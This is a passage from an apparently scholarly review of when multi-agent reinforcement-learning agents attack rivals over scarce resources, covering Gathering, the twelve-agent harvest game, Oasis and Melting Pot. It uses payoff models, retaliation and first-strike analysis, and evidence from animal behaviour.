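The same exception applies to a beam that hits several agents. If one attack removes $m$ rivals, the condition becomes $T>k(N-m)/m$. In the harvest game of Perolat and colleagues, the beam was 10 squares long and 5 wide, so it could hit a cluster of agents. With 12 agents, a shot that removes three of them is worthwhile if it takes less than about 8.3 steps, compared with 2.3 for a shot that removes one.

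The gain also depends on which rival is removed. Suppose three agents divide a scarce supply in proportion to their speed, and one is twice as fast as the other two. Tagging the fast agent increases a slow agent's total reward when $T>k$, but tagging the other slow agent does so only when $T>3k$. Chowdhury and Gürtler report a similar pattern in contests, where saboteurs usually target the strongest rival. In judo world championships, for example, fighters committed more penalized defensive acts against higher-ranked opponents.

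$N$ is the number of agents competing for the same apples, which may be much smaller than the number on the map. If twelve agents settle at four patches, three at each, an attacker shares the gain from removing a rival with only one other agent. An attack can then take up to 12.5 steps and still be worthwhile, compared with 2.3 if all twelve compete for the same apples. But the attacker loses much of this gain if an agent from another patch takes the removed agent's place.

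*Evolution of defense against depletion of local food resources* (Hinsch, Pen and Komdeur, 2012) simulates animals that can drive competitors away from nearby food. In the basic version of the model, aggression evolved only when food came in patches, and there was less aggression when the population was dense or fighting was more harmful to the animals. This fits the condition above, although the paper's main explanation is that an animal that loses a fight may have to leave its patch.

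Sharing is much less of a problem when animals fight over a single piece of food, because the winner takes all of it. In the model of Dubois and colleagues, aggression rises with the number of competitors if the animals fight in pairs. If several challengers can contest the same clump, aggression rises and then falls, as in the table, but for a different reason. With more competitors, an animal both gains more and loses more by defending the clump.

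Other models give conflicting predictions about the effect of crowding. In *Why do foragers fight for food?*, Vahl, van Doorn and Weissing compared several models built on the same basic game and found that more frequent meetings with competitors could lead to more fights, fewer fights or no change, depending on the model. They traced many of these conflicts to small differences in what animals can do in each model, such as whether an animal searching for food can behave differently from one that already has some.

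### Retaliation

So far, the victim has come back and gone on collecting. Suppose instead that it tags the attacker in return with probability $p$, which costs the attacker $T$ steps of its peaceful income. With two agents, the condition becomes

$$T\left[\min(c,s)-\min(c,s/2)\right]>(k+pT)\min(c,s/2)$$

When one agent can collect the whole supply, tagging is worthwhile as long as $p$ is less than $1-k/T$. In the example, the victim would have to retaliate more than 80% of the time to make the attack a loss. At a supply of 0.30, where the attacker gains only half an apple, a 14% chance of retaliation would make it a loss. The threat of retaliation therefore deters attacks most when apples are only slightly scarce, and least when the attacker has the most to gain.

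In a larger group, the attacker risks its whole income for a small share of the victim's. Under severe scarcity, $p$ must be less than $1/(N-1)-k/T$ for the attacker to gain from tagging. With the same $T$ and $k$, the limit is 30% for three agents and 5% for five.

Chowdhury and Gürtler cite laboratory contests as evidence that retaliation deters sabotage if victims know who harmed them and meet them again. But they also cite experiments in which people could retaliate against retaliation, and the harm escalated.

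How much two agents lose by feuding depends on the supply of apples, $s$. If they take turns tagging each other, so that each is alone half the time, each averages half of what a lone agent can collect. When a lone agent can collect everything, each averages $s/2$, the same as in peace, and they lose only the time they spend aiming. At a supply of 0.30 apples per step, a lone agent can collect only 0.20, so each averages 0.10 instead of 0.15. The loss is largest in full abundance, where each averages 0.10 instead of 0.20, even though an agent there has the least to gain from removing its rival.

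Retaliation matters less if the attack disables the victim for good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, gives a formula for a nuclear standoff as a point of comparison. If a first strike disarms the enemy with probability $\pi$, retaliation does damage $D$ and the strike itself costs $I$, then striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

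$$V^*=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With $I=1$ and $D=10$, a strike that works half the time is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 12. If the strike works nine times out of ten, the threshold falls to about 2.2. In Gathering, a tag disarms a rival only briefly. Removal in Territory is permanent, so the victim cannot retaliate, though other players still might.

### Striking first

An agent may also attack because it expects to be attacked. If the rival is about to tag it with probability $q$, tagging first saves it an expected $qT\min(c,s/2)$ apples, which belong on the gain side of the condition. In full abundance, this is the only gain, so tagging first is worthwhile when $q>k/T$, which is 20% in the example. At a supply of 0.36, where an attack would otherwise lose 0.4 apples, a 9% chance is enough.

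This is the fear motive from the definition of a social dilemma, and it can be self-fulfilling. When apples are fully abundant, neither agent needs the other's, but each has a reason to fire if it thinks the other probably will. Both are better off if neither expects an attack.

Random firing is unlikely to start such a conflict. At Gathering's final rate of random actions, an agent has about a 6% chance of firing at random within five steps, and it would still have to hit its rival twice.

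People seem to fear attacks that few would make without a reason. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of people build up earnings over many rounds, in any of which one player could "deactivate" the other. Victims lost all their earnings and most of their future income. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found a strong fear of pure nastiness, but no pure nastiness itself. Striking first is especially attractive in this game because the victim can never strike back. In Gathering, by contrast, a tag gives the attacker only $T$ steps of safety and may give a peaceful rival its first reason to fire.

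### Getting ahead instead of getting more

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker cares only about its own apples. If it instead cares about relative payoff (its lead over its co-players' average), it also benefits from the victim's loss.

Let $b$ be what each remaining agent collects per step when one agent isn't collecting. While the attacker chases and aims, it gets nothing and all its co-players get $b$, so it falls behind by $b$ per step for $k$ steps. While the victim is away, the attacker gets $b$, but the average of its co-players is only $b(N-2)/(N-1)$, so it gains $b/(N-1)$ per step for $T$ steps. Tagging pays when

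$$\frac{Tb}{N-1}>kb,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad T>k(N-1)$$

This is the same condition as under severe scarcity, but now it holds for any supply. In full abundance, an attacker in the two-agent example gives up 5 × 0.2 = 1 apple and deprives its rival of 25 × 0.2 = 5. The attacker takes a net loss of one apple but gains four relative to its rival.

Under severe scarcity, wanting more for oneself and wanting a lead over others result in the same choice, because the agents divide a fixed total and one can gain only what the others lose. When apples are plentiful, the two aims lead to different choices. Adding apples can therefore stop attacks by agents that want more for themselves, but in this model it has no effect on agents that want a lead. A larger group discourages both kinds of agent from attacking.

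A prize for the best performer can give an agent a reason to seek a lead over others, even if nobody wrote that goal into its reward. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example that when Microsoft's review system rated employees against each other, some withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead.

Natural selection can similarly favour harming rivals when competition is local. Harming a neighbour helps an animal's offspring most when they compete mainly with the neighbour's offspring. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, point out that the standard equation for how strategies spread rules out spite, because its stable strategies maximize payoffs, so they propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argue that local competition favours spite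 and that many earlier models that produced spite implicitly assumed local competition.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the scale of competition too. Cason, Riedl and colleagues varied it in a laboratory experiment and found more hurtful behaviour when competition was local (*Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*).

So local competition encourages attacks in two ways. An attacker that wants more apples shares its gain with fewer survivors, and an attacker that wants a lead has fewer co-players to outscore.

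### What the model leaves out

The model treats $T$ and $k$ as fixed. The designer of Gathering sets the removal time, but in nature that time depends partly on how far the loser runs. When Hinsch and colleagues let this distance evolve, losers in patchy environments stopped running far. Winning then brought little benefit, and aggression disappeared or fell sharply. Where food was evenly spread, losers ran a long way because they could find food anywhere. This made attacking worthwhile unless the population was dense.

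An attacker's losses can also depend on how the victim responds. In the model above, larger losses from attacking always make attacks less attractive. Hinsch and colleagues found the opposite in a version where one animal decided whether to attack and the other then decided whether to fight back. Animals seldom attacked when a fight would bring small losses, but they attacked more when it would bring very large ones, because most targets then backed down and attackers rarely had to fight.

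*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) adds another variable, the share of resources that agents put into contests. In the paper, fighters compete for resources without contributing any, and they can sustain themselves only if this share is above a critical level. Below that level there is too little to win, even if fighters lose little by attacking.

Aiming errors are easier to add. If each attempt takes five steps and succeeds 40% of the time, a successful tag takes 12.5 steps on average, and the limit in the two-agent example falls from 0.33 to 0.27. Rivals that learn to dodge would lower it further.

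If a rival never fires back, attacking it repeatedly does not change the condition under which an attack is profitable, because neither the attacker's loss nor its gain changes from one attack to the next. Repeated attacks become more profitable if the attacker can wait where the victim reappears, as in Paintball. The model has a fixed supply of apples, so it does not cover cases where removing a harvester lets a shrinking stock recover.

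Finally, agents can fail to learn an attack that would increase their rewards. According to Leibo and colleagues, aggression in Gathering is harder to learn than peaceful collecting, because an agent has to aim at a moving rival but can collect apples while mostly ignoring it. They found that agents with larger neural networks attacked more. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, apparently because the extra experience helped them avoid the beam more than it helped them aim it.

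## Does scarcity lead learning agents to attack?

In Gathering, agents that learn by trial and error attack more when apples are scarce. The main evidence is still the 2017 experiment in which Leibo and colleagues introduced the game. Later studies support parts of their account, but few both vary the food supply and let agents attack.

### The Gathering experiment

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learning agents in many versions of Gathering that differed only in how long apples and tagged agents took to return. After 40 million training steps, or 40,000 episodes, the researchers compared how often the agents fired.

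Agents became highly aggressive when apples returned slowly or tagged agents were removed for a long time, and fired less when apples or tagged agents returned quickly. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

A longer removal time benefits the agent that fires and harms it only if the rival fires back. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost", which fits its effect on the agent that gets hit but makes one of these results sound odd, because agents fought more when the removal time was longer.

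### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues also played their cooperating and defecting policies against each other to test whether Gathering is a social dilemma, since more firing alone doesn't make it one. They drew one cooperator and one defector at random for each of the two players, played each pairing for one episode and entered the rewards in a two-by-two table. They repeated this with new draws until the average in each cell settled. They built a separate table for each combination of apple return time and removal time.

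Most of the versions that met the definition of a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, so they contained both greed and fear. The earlier two-agent example shows how both can arise. The supply is 0.30 apples per step, each agent can collect at most 0.20, and an attack takes 5 steps and removes the rival for 25. An aggressive agent attacks whenever its rival is in play, and two aggressive agents take turns tagging each other. Over 1,000 steps, an agent then collects about this many apples:

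| | Against a peaceful rival | Against an aggressive rival |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful agent | 150 | 33 |
| Aggressive agent | 167 | 83 |

If both agents are peaceful, each collects 150 apples. An agent that attacks a peaceful one collects 167, so greed, the gain from attacking, is 17 apples. If both are aggressive, each collects only 83, but an agent that becomes peaceful alone collects 33. Fear, the loss from being peaceful against an aggressive agent, is therefore 50 apples.

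If the supply rises to 0.36, two peaceful agents collect 180 apples each and the other three figures stay the same. Greed falls to −13 and fear stays at 50, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. In this example, extra apples remove the incentive to attack a peaceful rival, but an agent facing an aggressive rival still does better by attacking.

The amount of fear also depends on small details of the rules. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) used a version of Gathering with regrowing apples, in which two agents could originally tag each other in the same step. The paper reports that agents ended up locking each other out of play, so neither could earn anything, and the researchers changed the rule to prevent this. In the example above, a complete lockout would reduce the 83 apples to zero, less than the 33 that a peaceful agent gets. This would remove fear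 but leave greed, as in Chicken. Learning agents can evidently get stuck in mutual attack even when neither gains from it.

Leibo and colleagues took their cooperators and defectors from different environments, so the two sets may have differed in more than aggression. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, kept the environment the same and changed the rewards instead. During training, agent $i$ received

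$$r_i'=r_i+w\,r_j$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward, $r_j$ is the other agent's reward and $w$ is the weight it gives to the other agent. A weight of 0 produced the defecting policy and a weight of 0.5 the cooperative one. Wang and colleagues then blended the two policies in different proportions and matched the blends against each other.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent earned more against a given rival as its own policy became less cooperative, but both earned less when both became less cooperative. This Prisoner's Dilemma pattern appeared with a different algorithm, an actor-critic method, which trains one part of the network to choose actions and another to estimate how well they will turn out. Apples always returned after 40 steps and tagged agents after 20, so the results support the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs but don't test whether scarcity makes agents aggressive.

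### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents' discount factor. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, attacked more, as one would expect when the benefit of an attack comes later. But when apples were extremely abundant, even the most patient agents didn't learn to attack. This is good evidence that the agents attacked to get more apples.

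A larger memory had the opposite effect, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to better evasion. A deep Q-learning agent stores its recent experience and learns from random samples of it, discarding the oldest as new experience comes in. Leibo and colleagues compared a store of 100,000 steps, about 100 full episodes, with one of a million. Wang and colleagues point out that stored experience goes out of date when the other agent is also learning, which suggests another explanation. An agent with the larger store may be learning to aim from episodes hundreds back, when its rival moved differently. We can't tell from the firing rate alone which explanation is right.

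DeepMind reported that agents with larger neural networks attacked more at every level of scarcity. The standard network had only two layers of 32 units, so a larger one could have made agents more aggressive simply by improving their aim.

Leibo and colleagues used the game Wolfpack to show that larger networks don't make agents more aggressive in every game. Two "wolves" chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are in range. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the set distance was larger. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

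In Wolfpack, larger networks led to more cooperation, because hunting together takes more coordination than hunting alone. As in Gathering, a higher discount factor led to more defection and a larger memory led to less. Wolfpack's payoff matrices included Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. A larger network can therefore have opposite effects in two games with the same kind of payoff matrix, depending on whether cooperating or defecting is harder to learn.

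Coordinated hunting may not require much capacity, though. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* describes predators that coordinated by a fairly simple rule linking their actions to distances they had learned to recognise. The rule also worked against prey controlled by people. The difference Leibo and colleagues found between small networks may therefore not continue as networks become much larger.

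### Counting shots is an imperfect measure

A count of shots can mislead because it leaves out how many hit, as a later simulation shows. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), large populations of agents evolved through reproduction and mutation, without any rewards. In one comparison, agents with a wide field of view made 0.015 attacks per step and killed 0.73 agents per attack, while agents that couldn't see made 0.032 attacks per step and killed 0.31 agents per attack. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.011 and 0.010 kills per agent per step, so the sighted agents killed at about the same rate despite attacking half as often.

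The measure that Leibo and colleagues used could also exaggerate the effect of removal time, because they divided the number of shots by the number of steps in which both agents were in play. Suppose an agent fires 10 times in 1,000 steps, regardless of what its rival is doing. The rate is 0.010 if the rival is always in play, but 0.025 if the rival is out of play for 600 steps. It is unclear from their description whether they left out shots fired while the rival was out of play. If they didn't, longer removals could raise the rate without changing the agent's behaviour.

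The size of the effects is also hard to judge, because Leibo and colleagues plot them without listing the values. The experiment had only two agents, so an attacker never had to share its gain with bystanders. All the agents used the same type of learning algorithm. These limitations give little reason to doubt that scarcity increased firing in Gathering, but they make it less certain that the same would happen in larger groups or with other learning algorithms.

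### Later experiments on food supply

Researchers still use Gathering, but Gallego and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) both did not vary how long apples took to reappear. Others have moved to language models. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents could attack each other or share.

An experiment with much larger groups comes closer to a test of scarcity. Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, put 160 pieces of food in a world where agents could kill each other. They compared groups of 230 and 630 agents after training:

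| Agents | Food per agent | Survivors | Deaths | Share that died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 0.70 | 227 | 3 | 1.3% |
| 630 | 0.25 | 490 | 140 | 22% |

In the larger group, agents near the food rushed to eat it, while those further away started killing others. This fits the idea that agents are more likely to attack when they give up little by doing so, since an agent far from the food has few other ways to earn a reward.

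But the larger group was also more crowded, so each agent had more potential victims nearby. Agents also received a reward for killing, although it was smaller than the reward for food and came with a small penalty. All the agents used one policy, and the stated aim of training was to increase their combined reward. Both groups ate all 160 pieces of food, so killing couldn't have increased the total amount eaten. The reward for killing may therefore explain many of the deaths. The experiment is consistent with an effect of scarcity, but it is weaker evidence than Gathering, where tagging brings no reward of its own.

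Scarcity is more severe in Oasis, a world with three agents and one source of food used in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020). Agents receive a reward of 1 for each step they stay alive. Dying brings a penalty of 100 and puts an agent out of play for 100 steps. Agents start with 20 units of health and lose 1 per step, and an attack takes 5 units from its target. The food restores a total of 2.1 to 2.7 units per step, depending on the episode, which is enough for two agents but not three.

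If three agents peacefully shared 2.4 units per step, each would get 0.8 and lose 1, so all three would run out of health after 100 steps. If one died, the other two would get 1.2 each and could survive. Removing a rival in Oasis is therefore worth more than the extra food alone would suggest, because it can keep the remaining agents from starving.

Baker trained some agents with rewards shared to varying degrees, while leaving them unsure how much they shared with whom. In a test where every agent earned only its own rewards, they died less often than agents trained only on their own rewards. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among the agents trained on their own rewards, but in some groups trained with shared rewards, up to 90% of the deaths fell on a single agent. Baker takes this as a sign that two agents had teamed up and mostly kept the third from the food.

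Oasis shows that learning agents can end up in harmful conflict when there isn't enough food for everyone. It doesn't show how much of that conflict is due to scarcity, because Baker didn't compare it with a version that had enough food for all three agents. The number of deaths is also a poor measure of aggression here, since an agent would starve even if nobody attacked.

In the harvest game of Perolat and colleagues, twelve agents began tagging each other when apples became scarce, but as training continued, they learned to do so in situations of "greater and greater abundance". Scarcity may therefore be what first made tagging worthwhile. In Gathering, by contrast, agents remained peaceful if apples were abundant enough. One important difference is that Gathering's apples always return after a fixed wait, while in the harvest game a patch that looks full can still run out if too many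 agents pick from it.

Food supply can also affect the number of competitors. Bejjani and colleagues varied how much of the map had food at the start, in a world where agents could reproduce but not attack. The population peaked at an average of 1,608 agents when one sixteenth of the squares had food, and at 5,353 when half did. Eight times as many food squares therefore produced a peak only about 3.3 times as high. In Gathering the number of agents is fixed, so extra apples always mean more apples per agent, but in a population that can grow, new competitors take up part of the extra supply.

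### Other reasons agents attack

Studies in which attacks do less damage give some support for the effect of removal time. In a separate experiment, Bejjani and colleagues reduced the damage per attack from 10 health points, enough to kill any agent at once, to 5. Agents evolved to attack much less often, and fewer of their attacks killed anyone. A further reduction to 2.5 had a smaller effect. In this world, unlike Gathering, an attacker can eat the resources its victim leaves behind, so weaker attacks also make food harder to get.

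In the version of Clean Up used in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only moves the target to a random place on the map. The target can start collecting again immediately, so the attacker gains little time alone with the apples. Firing tended to decrease during training with every algorithm tested, settling at 50 to 100 shots per run. In Gathering, by contrast, training almost always increased firing when it had any effect. The two games differ in other ways, and untrained agents fire at random quite often, so some decrease is likely whenever firing doesn't increase reward. Still, we would expect this result if agents learn to fire mainly to gain time without a rival.

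Agents can also become aggressive because of the agents they train with. For one test in Territory, where agents claim resources by painting them, Agapiou and colleagues used a background agent that frequently attacked others and tried to take their resources. It had never received extra reward for attacking, but became aggressive by playing with some agents that had.

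## What happens when the shared resource can be used up?

In Gathering, every apple returns after a fixed wait, however many the agents take, but in a common-pool resource such as a fishery, less grows back when less is left. An agent can therefore lower its co-players' future rewards by collecting too much, without attacking anyone. The best-known experiment on learning agents here is the 2017 harvesting game of Perolat and colleagues, who adapted it from experiments with people.

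### The human experiments behind the game

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan and colleagues had groups of five people collect tokens worth two cents each on a shared 29-by-29 computer grid. The grid started with 210 tokens, and new ones appeared faster where more were left. A group could collect about 665 tokens in a four-minute period by keeping about half the squares filled and taking the remaining tokens just before the end. If it took everything at once, it would get little more than the original 210.

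In some periods, players could give up one token to take two from another player, and in others they could exchange text messages beforehand. Groups that started with neither option emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and did so faster in their second and third periods.

Fines alone didn't solve the problem. In the statistical analysis, allowing fines changed a group's harvest by about 4 tokens, well within the margin of error, while allowing messages raised it by about 92. According to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), Arizona State University's account of the research, groups that could communicate almost always made their own harvesting rules. Cooperation broke down only when one or two members ignored the rules.

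Players who were fined slowed down if the group had been able to communicate, but otherwise kept harvesting like everyone else. Janssen and colleagues suggest that without messages, these players couldn't tell what they had done wrong. Raihani and Bshary start from a definition under which a fine that changes nothing isn't punishment. Here it wasn't profitable harm either, because the player who imposed it lost one token and half a token of their lead over the average of their four co-players. About 13% of fined players in the periods without messages fined someone in return, and many players said that fear of retaliation had kept them from using fines.

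Perolat and colleagues replaced the people with independent Q-learners and the fine with a "time-out beam". They argued that the beam was more realistic because it acts within the game instead of only changing the scores. Unlike a fine, the beam also prevents an agent from harvesting while it is out of play.

### The rules of the harvesting game

Twelve agents move around a grid and receive a reward of 1 for each apple. The chance that an empty square regrows its apple at each step depends on the number of apples within two squares of it:

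- with no apples nearby, the chance is 0;
- with one or two, it is 0.01;
- with three or four, it is 0.05;
- with five or more, it is 0.1.

Once the agents have emptied a patch, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The beam removes every agent in its path for 25 steps and gives no one a reward or penalty, so, as in Gathering, the attacker loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming.

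### Why agents with rivals take the last apple

In a plus-shaped patch of five squares, every square is within two squares of the others. If one apple is left, the four empty squares produce a new one after about 25 steps on average, and a third apple takes about another 33 steps. From then on, an agent that always leaves three apples and picks any extra ones gets about one every ten steps. If 500 steps remain, an agent that spares the last apple therefore gets more than 40 apples instead of one.

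Later rewards count for less, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the future harvest is still worth about 5.9 apples now, so a lone agent should spare the last apple unless the episode is almost over. Perolat and colleagues tested a lone learner on a small map where an agent moving at random sometimes ate everything. The learner came close to the best possible route, which kept the apples growing.

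Sharing the patch changes the calculation. Suppose several agents would split the future harvest equally, and all the others would spare the last apple:

| Agents sharing the patch | Value of sparing the last apple, to each agent | Value of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 1 |

With six or more agents, each agent gains by taking the last apple even if it can trust the others to leave it. Research on social dilemmas calls this incentive "greed".

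Even in a smaller group, fear that a rival will take the last apple can lead an agent to take it first. If an agent has the patch to itself, but the chance that a rival will come by and empty it exceeds about 3% per step, the agent does better to take the last apple immediately. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the dilemma in Melting Pot's version of the game to this risk, since an agent without rivals has no reason to take the last apple until near the end of the game.

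The harm can be much larger than the gain. If twelve agents would have shared the patch for another 500 steps, the one that takes the last apple gains 1 and the other eleven lose about 40 between them. A victim that collects an apple every ten steps would lose only 2.5 from a tag. Like taking a partner's coin in Coins, depleting the patch is profitable and harms others as a by-product of collecting. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which uses a ten-agent version of the game, counts harvesting the last apples as defection, along with zapping agents that haven't defected.

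One agent's restraint does little to protect a shared resource, because the others can take whatever it leaves. In the harvest game of *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues told some language-model agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. The self-interested agents earned more however many of their co-players were group-minded, so the game contained both greed (an incentive to exploit cooperators) and fear (an incentive to avoid being exploited).

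### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues trained all twelve agents together on an open map they had designed so that one agent couldn't use up the shared resource alone but several easily could. Training went through three phases.

**Naivety, up to about episode 900.** The agents at first acted at random and ate the apples they came across. Plenty of apples remained, and the total harvest was near its peak. The agents then learned to head for the densest patches and not to use the beam, so peace rose. This fits the earlier condition for profitable tagging, since apples were still plentiful.

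**The tragedy phase began at about episode 900.** Each agent had learned to harvest so quickly that together they left the apples no time to recover. In one recorded episode, every apple was gone by about step 500. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when they were acting at random.

**Maturity** began at about episode 1,500. Agents first fought when apples were very scarce, because tagging a rival let an agent take the apples the rival would have eaten. They then learned to tag each other even when more apples were left. Peace fell steadily, while the total harvest and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

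Perolat and colleagues don't explain in detail why tagging spread to situations with more apples. One likely reason is that tagging a rival can protect future growth as well as free up the apples already there. If the five-square patch has one apple left and a rival is gone for 25 steps, the patch has a 63% chance of growing at least one more in that time. Tagging a rival while several apples remain protects a patch that is growing faster.

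### How the harvest rose as peace fell

A tagged agent stops harvesting, which leaves more apples to support regrowth. Perolat and colleagues describe this as reducing the effective population size.

Suppose the patches on a map can together replace at most one apple per step, and each agent picks one every ten steps. Twelve agents then take 1.2 apples per step, more than can grow back. The stock shrinks, growth slows and the patches die. If they die at step 500, the group has collected about 600 apples, or 50 each.

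Suppose that tagging always keeps three agents out of play. Peace falls from 12 to 9, but the remaining nine together take only 0.9 apples per step, which the patches can replace. Over 1,000 steps, the group collects about 900 apples, or an average of 75 for each of the twelve agents, even though each spends a quarter of the episode out of play. Keeping three agents out for the whole episode would take 120 successful tags.

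In this example, an agent can lose apples every time it is tagged and still end up with more than if nobody had used the beam. The agents learned only from their own rewards, so the benefit to the stock was a side effect of attacks that increased the attacker's own reward.

Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the tagging beam on the same map. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. This is the most direct evidence that tagging preserved the apples, since the recovery in the main experiment could otherwise have come from agents slowly learning restraint. But the researchers comment only on sustainability in this comparison, not on the total harvest, so how much tagging increased the harvest is less clear.

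### Reading the Schelling diagrams

Even if some tagging helps the group, more tagging may not. To examine this, Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different numbers of taggers, which use the beam, and non-taggers, which don't. They plotted three curves in a Schelling diagram:

- the average return of a tagger, against the number of non-taggers in the group;
- the average return of a non-tagger, against the number of *other* non-taggers;
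- the average return of the whole group, against the number of non-taggers.

As in other Schelling diagrams, comparing the first two curves at the same point shows which choice gives an agent more reward, given what its co-players do.

After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more reward by tagging whatever the others did, which made tagging a dominant strategy. If every agent follows this incentive, all twelve will tag. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

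The group's average return, however, was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers. That mix isn't stable, because any of the seven non-taggers would gain by starting to tag. If all seven did, the average return would fall. The average was also lower in a group with no taggers.

The diagrams also show how one agent's choice affects the others. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the other agents. The agents were learning not to tag at that point, even though each would have been better off if more of its co-players had tagged. After 3,000 episodes, in groups with more than five non-taggers, an additional non-tagger raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers.

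The late pattern makes sense if taggers benefit from having fewer co-players that can tag them, while non-taggers face more competition for the apples they can reach. This explanation fits a separate experiment in the same paper, in which only one agent could tag. That agent kept others out of a small territory, and the non-taggers generally depleted the rest of the map.

The diagrams compare only two kinds of policy, so the optimum of seven non-taggers is the best mix of those two, and other behaviour might do better. Including an agent that spared the last apple and never fired might have changed the result. The optimum also depends on the map, the number of agents and how fast apples regrow.

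"Cooperation" can also mean different things in this game. In the 2017 diagrams, the choice is between tagging and not tagging, whereas the dilemma in *OpenSocialJax* is mainly about taking apples or leaving them to regrow. An agent can cooperate in one sense but not the other, for example by never tagging anyone but eating every apple, or by guarding a patch with the beam and harvesting it carefully.

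### How later versions changed the rules

Melting Pot includes the game as Commons Harvest. According to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), seven agents harvest from four large and two small patches. Guo and colleagues include three versions in *SocialJax*, two of which have rooms that one or two agents can guard.

HarvestPatch separates the patches completely, so apples in one patch can't help another recover. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) call the last apple in a patch an "endangered apple". They trained groups of six agents on many generated maps with different numbers and sizes of patches.

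| | 2017 harvesting game | Commons Harvest | HarvestPatch, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Which apples help regrowth | Those within two squares | Those within two squares | All those in the same patch |
| Chance of regrowth with one apple | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| With two | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| With three or four | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| With five or more | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
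| Removal time | 25 steps | Varies with the version | 50 steps |

The largest change is to nearly empty patches. In the five-square patch, a single remaining apple now takes about 250 steps to produce another, compared with 25 under the 2017 rules. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future harvest from sparing it has a present value of only about 0.84 apples, so even a lone agent would do slightly better to take it, unless the agent had a higher discount factor. In a patch of 13 squares, where more squares can regrow at once, the same calculation gives a value of about 11 apples, so a lone agent should spare the last apple.

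The timing of an attack also matters more under these rules. When one apple is left in the five-square patch, even removing a rival for 50 steps gives the patch only an 18% chance of growing another, so an agent that wants to protect a small patch has to keep rivals away while several apples are still there.

An earlier version of HarvestPatch, used in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), had a fine instead of a time-out. Using the beam reduced an agent's reward by 1 and its target's by 50. Selfish agents used it so often early in training that their returns were negative. They soon learned to stop, but they couldn't consistently avoid depleting the patches. The fined agent stayed in play, so the beam gave the apples no time to recover. Fines alone also failed to protect the resource in the 2010 experiment with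 people, while removal helped in the 2017 game. The three experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that attacks protect a resource mainly by taking harvesters out of play.

### When attacks protect the resource

Removing an agent can raise the total harvest only if the group is taking more than the resource can replace. In the example with nine active agents, the patches can already replace everything the agents take, so keeping three more out of play would reduce the harvest from 0.9 to 0.6 apples per step. Tagging can't increase the future supply in Gathering either, because leaving an apple on the map doesn't help other apples grow.

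The 2017 results don't show that agents targeted those that overharvested, or that tagged agents became more careful when they returned. Removing agents at random would also have eased the pressure on the apples, because fewer agents would have been harvesting. The attacks therefore look more like harm that benefited the attacker and also helped the group than like punishment.

Melting Pot has two test scenarios in which more selective attacks would help. In both, five focal agents share the Commons Harvest: Open map with two background agents that harvest unsustainably. Agapiou and colleagues say that the focal agents should harvest sustainably and zap the background agents whenever they come too close to a patch. This is easier in the scenario where the background agents never fire than in the one where they shoot readily and dodge well. In either scenario, zapping protects the apples only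 if the focal agents don't then eat the last ones themselves.

A recent experiment also suggests that tagging may not reliably lead to recovery. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten ordinary Q-learners in a version of the game with a time-out beam. Their average return peaked near 67 apples per agent, then fell to about 50 as they learned to deplete the patches. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Wu reports no recovery, although training lasted 10,000 episodes, far longer than the agents in the 2017 experiment needed to recover. The two studies used different maps and networks, and Wu's agents could see much less of their surroundings, so it isn't clear what made the difference.

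Agents can also harvest more without tagging each other more. When Wu also rewarded agents for having a good reputation, they collected more than 110 apples each and spent less time out of play than the ordinary learners.

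## When does it pay to shut others out of an area?

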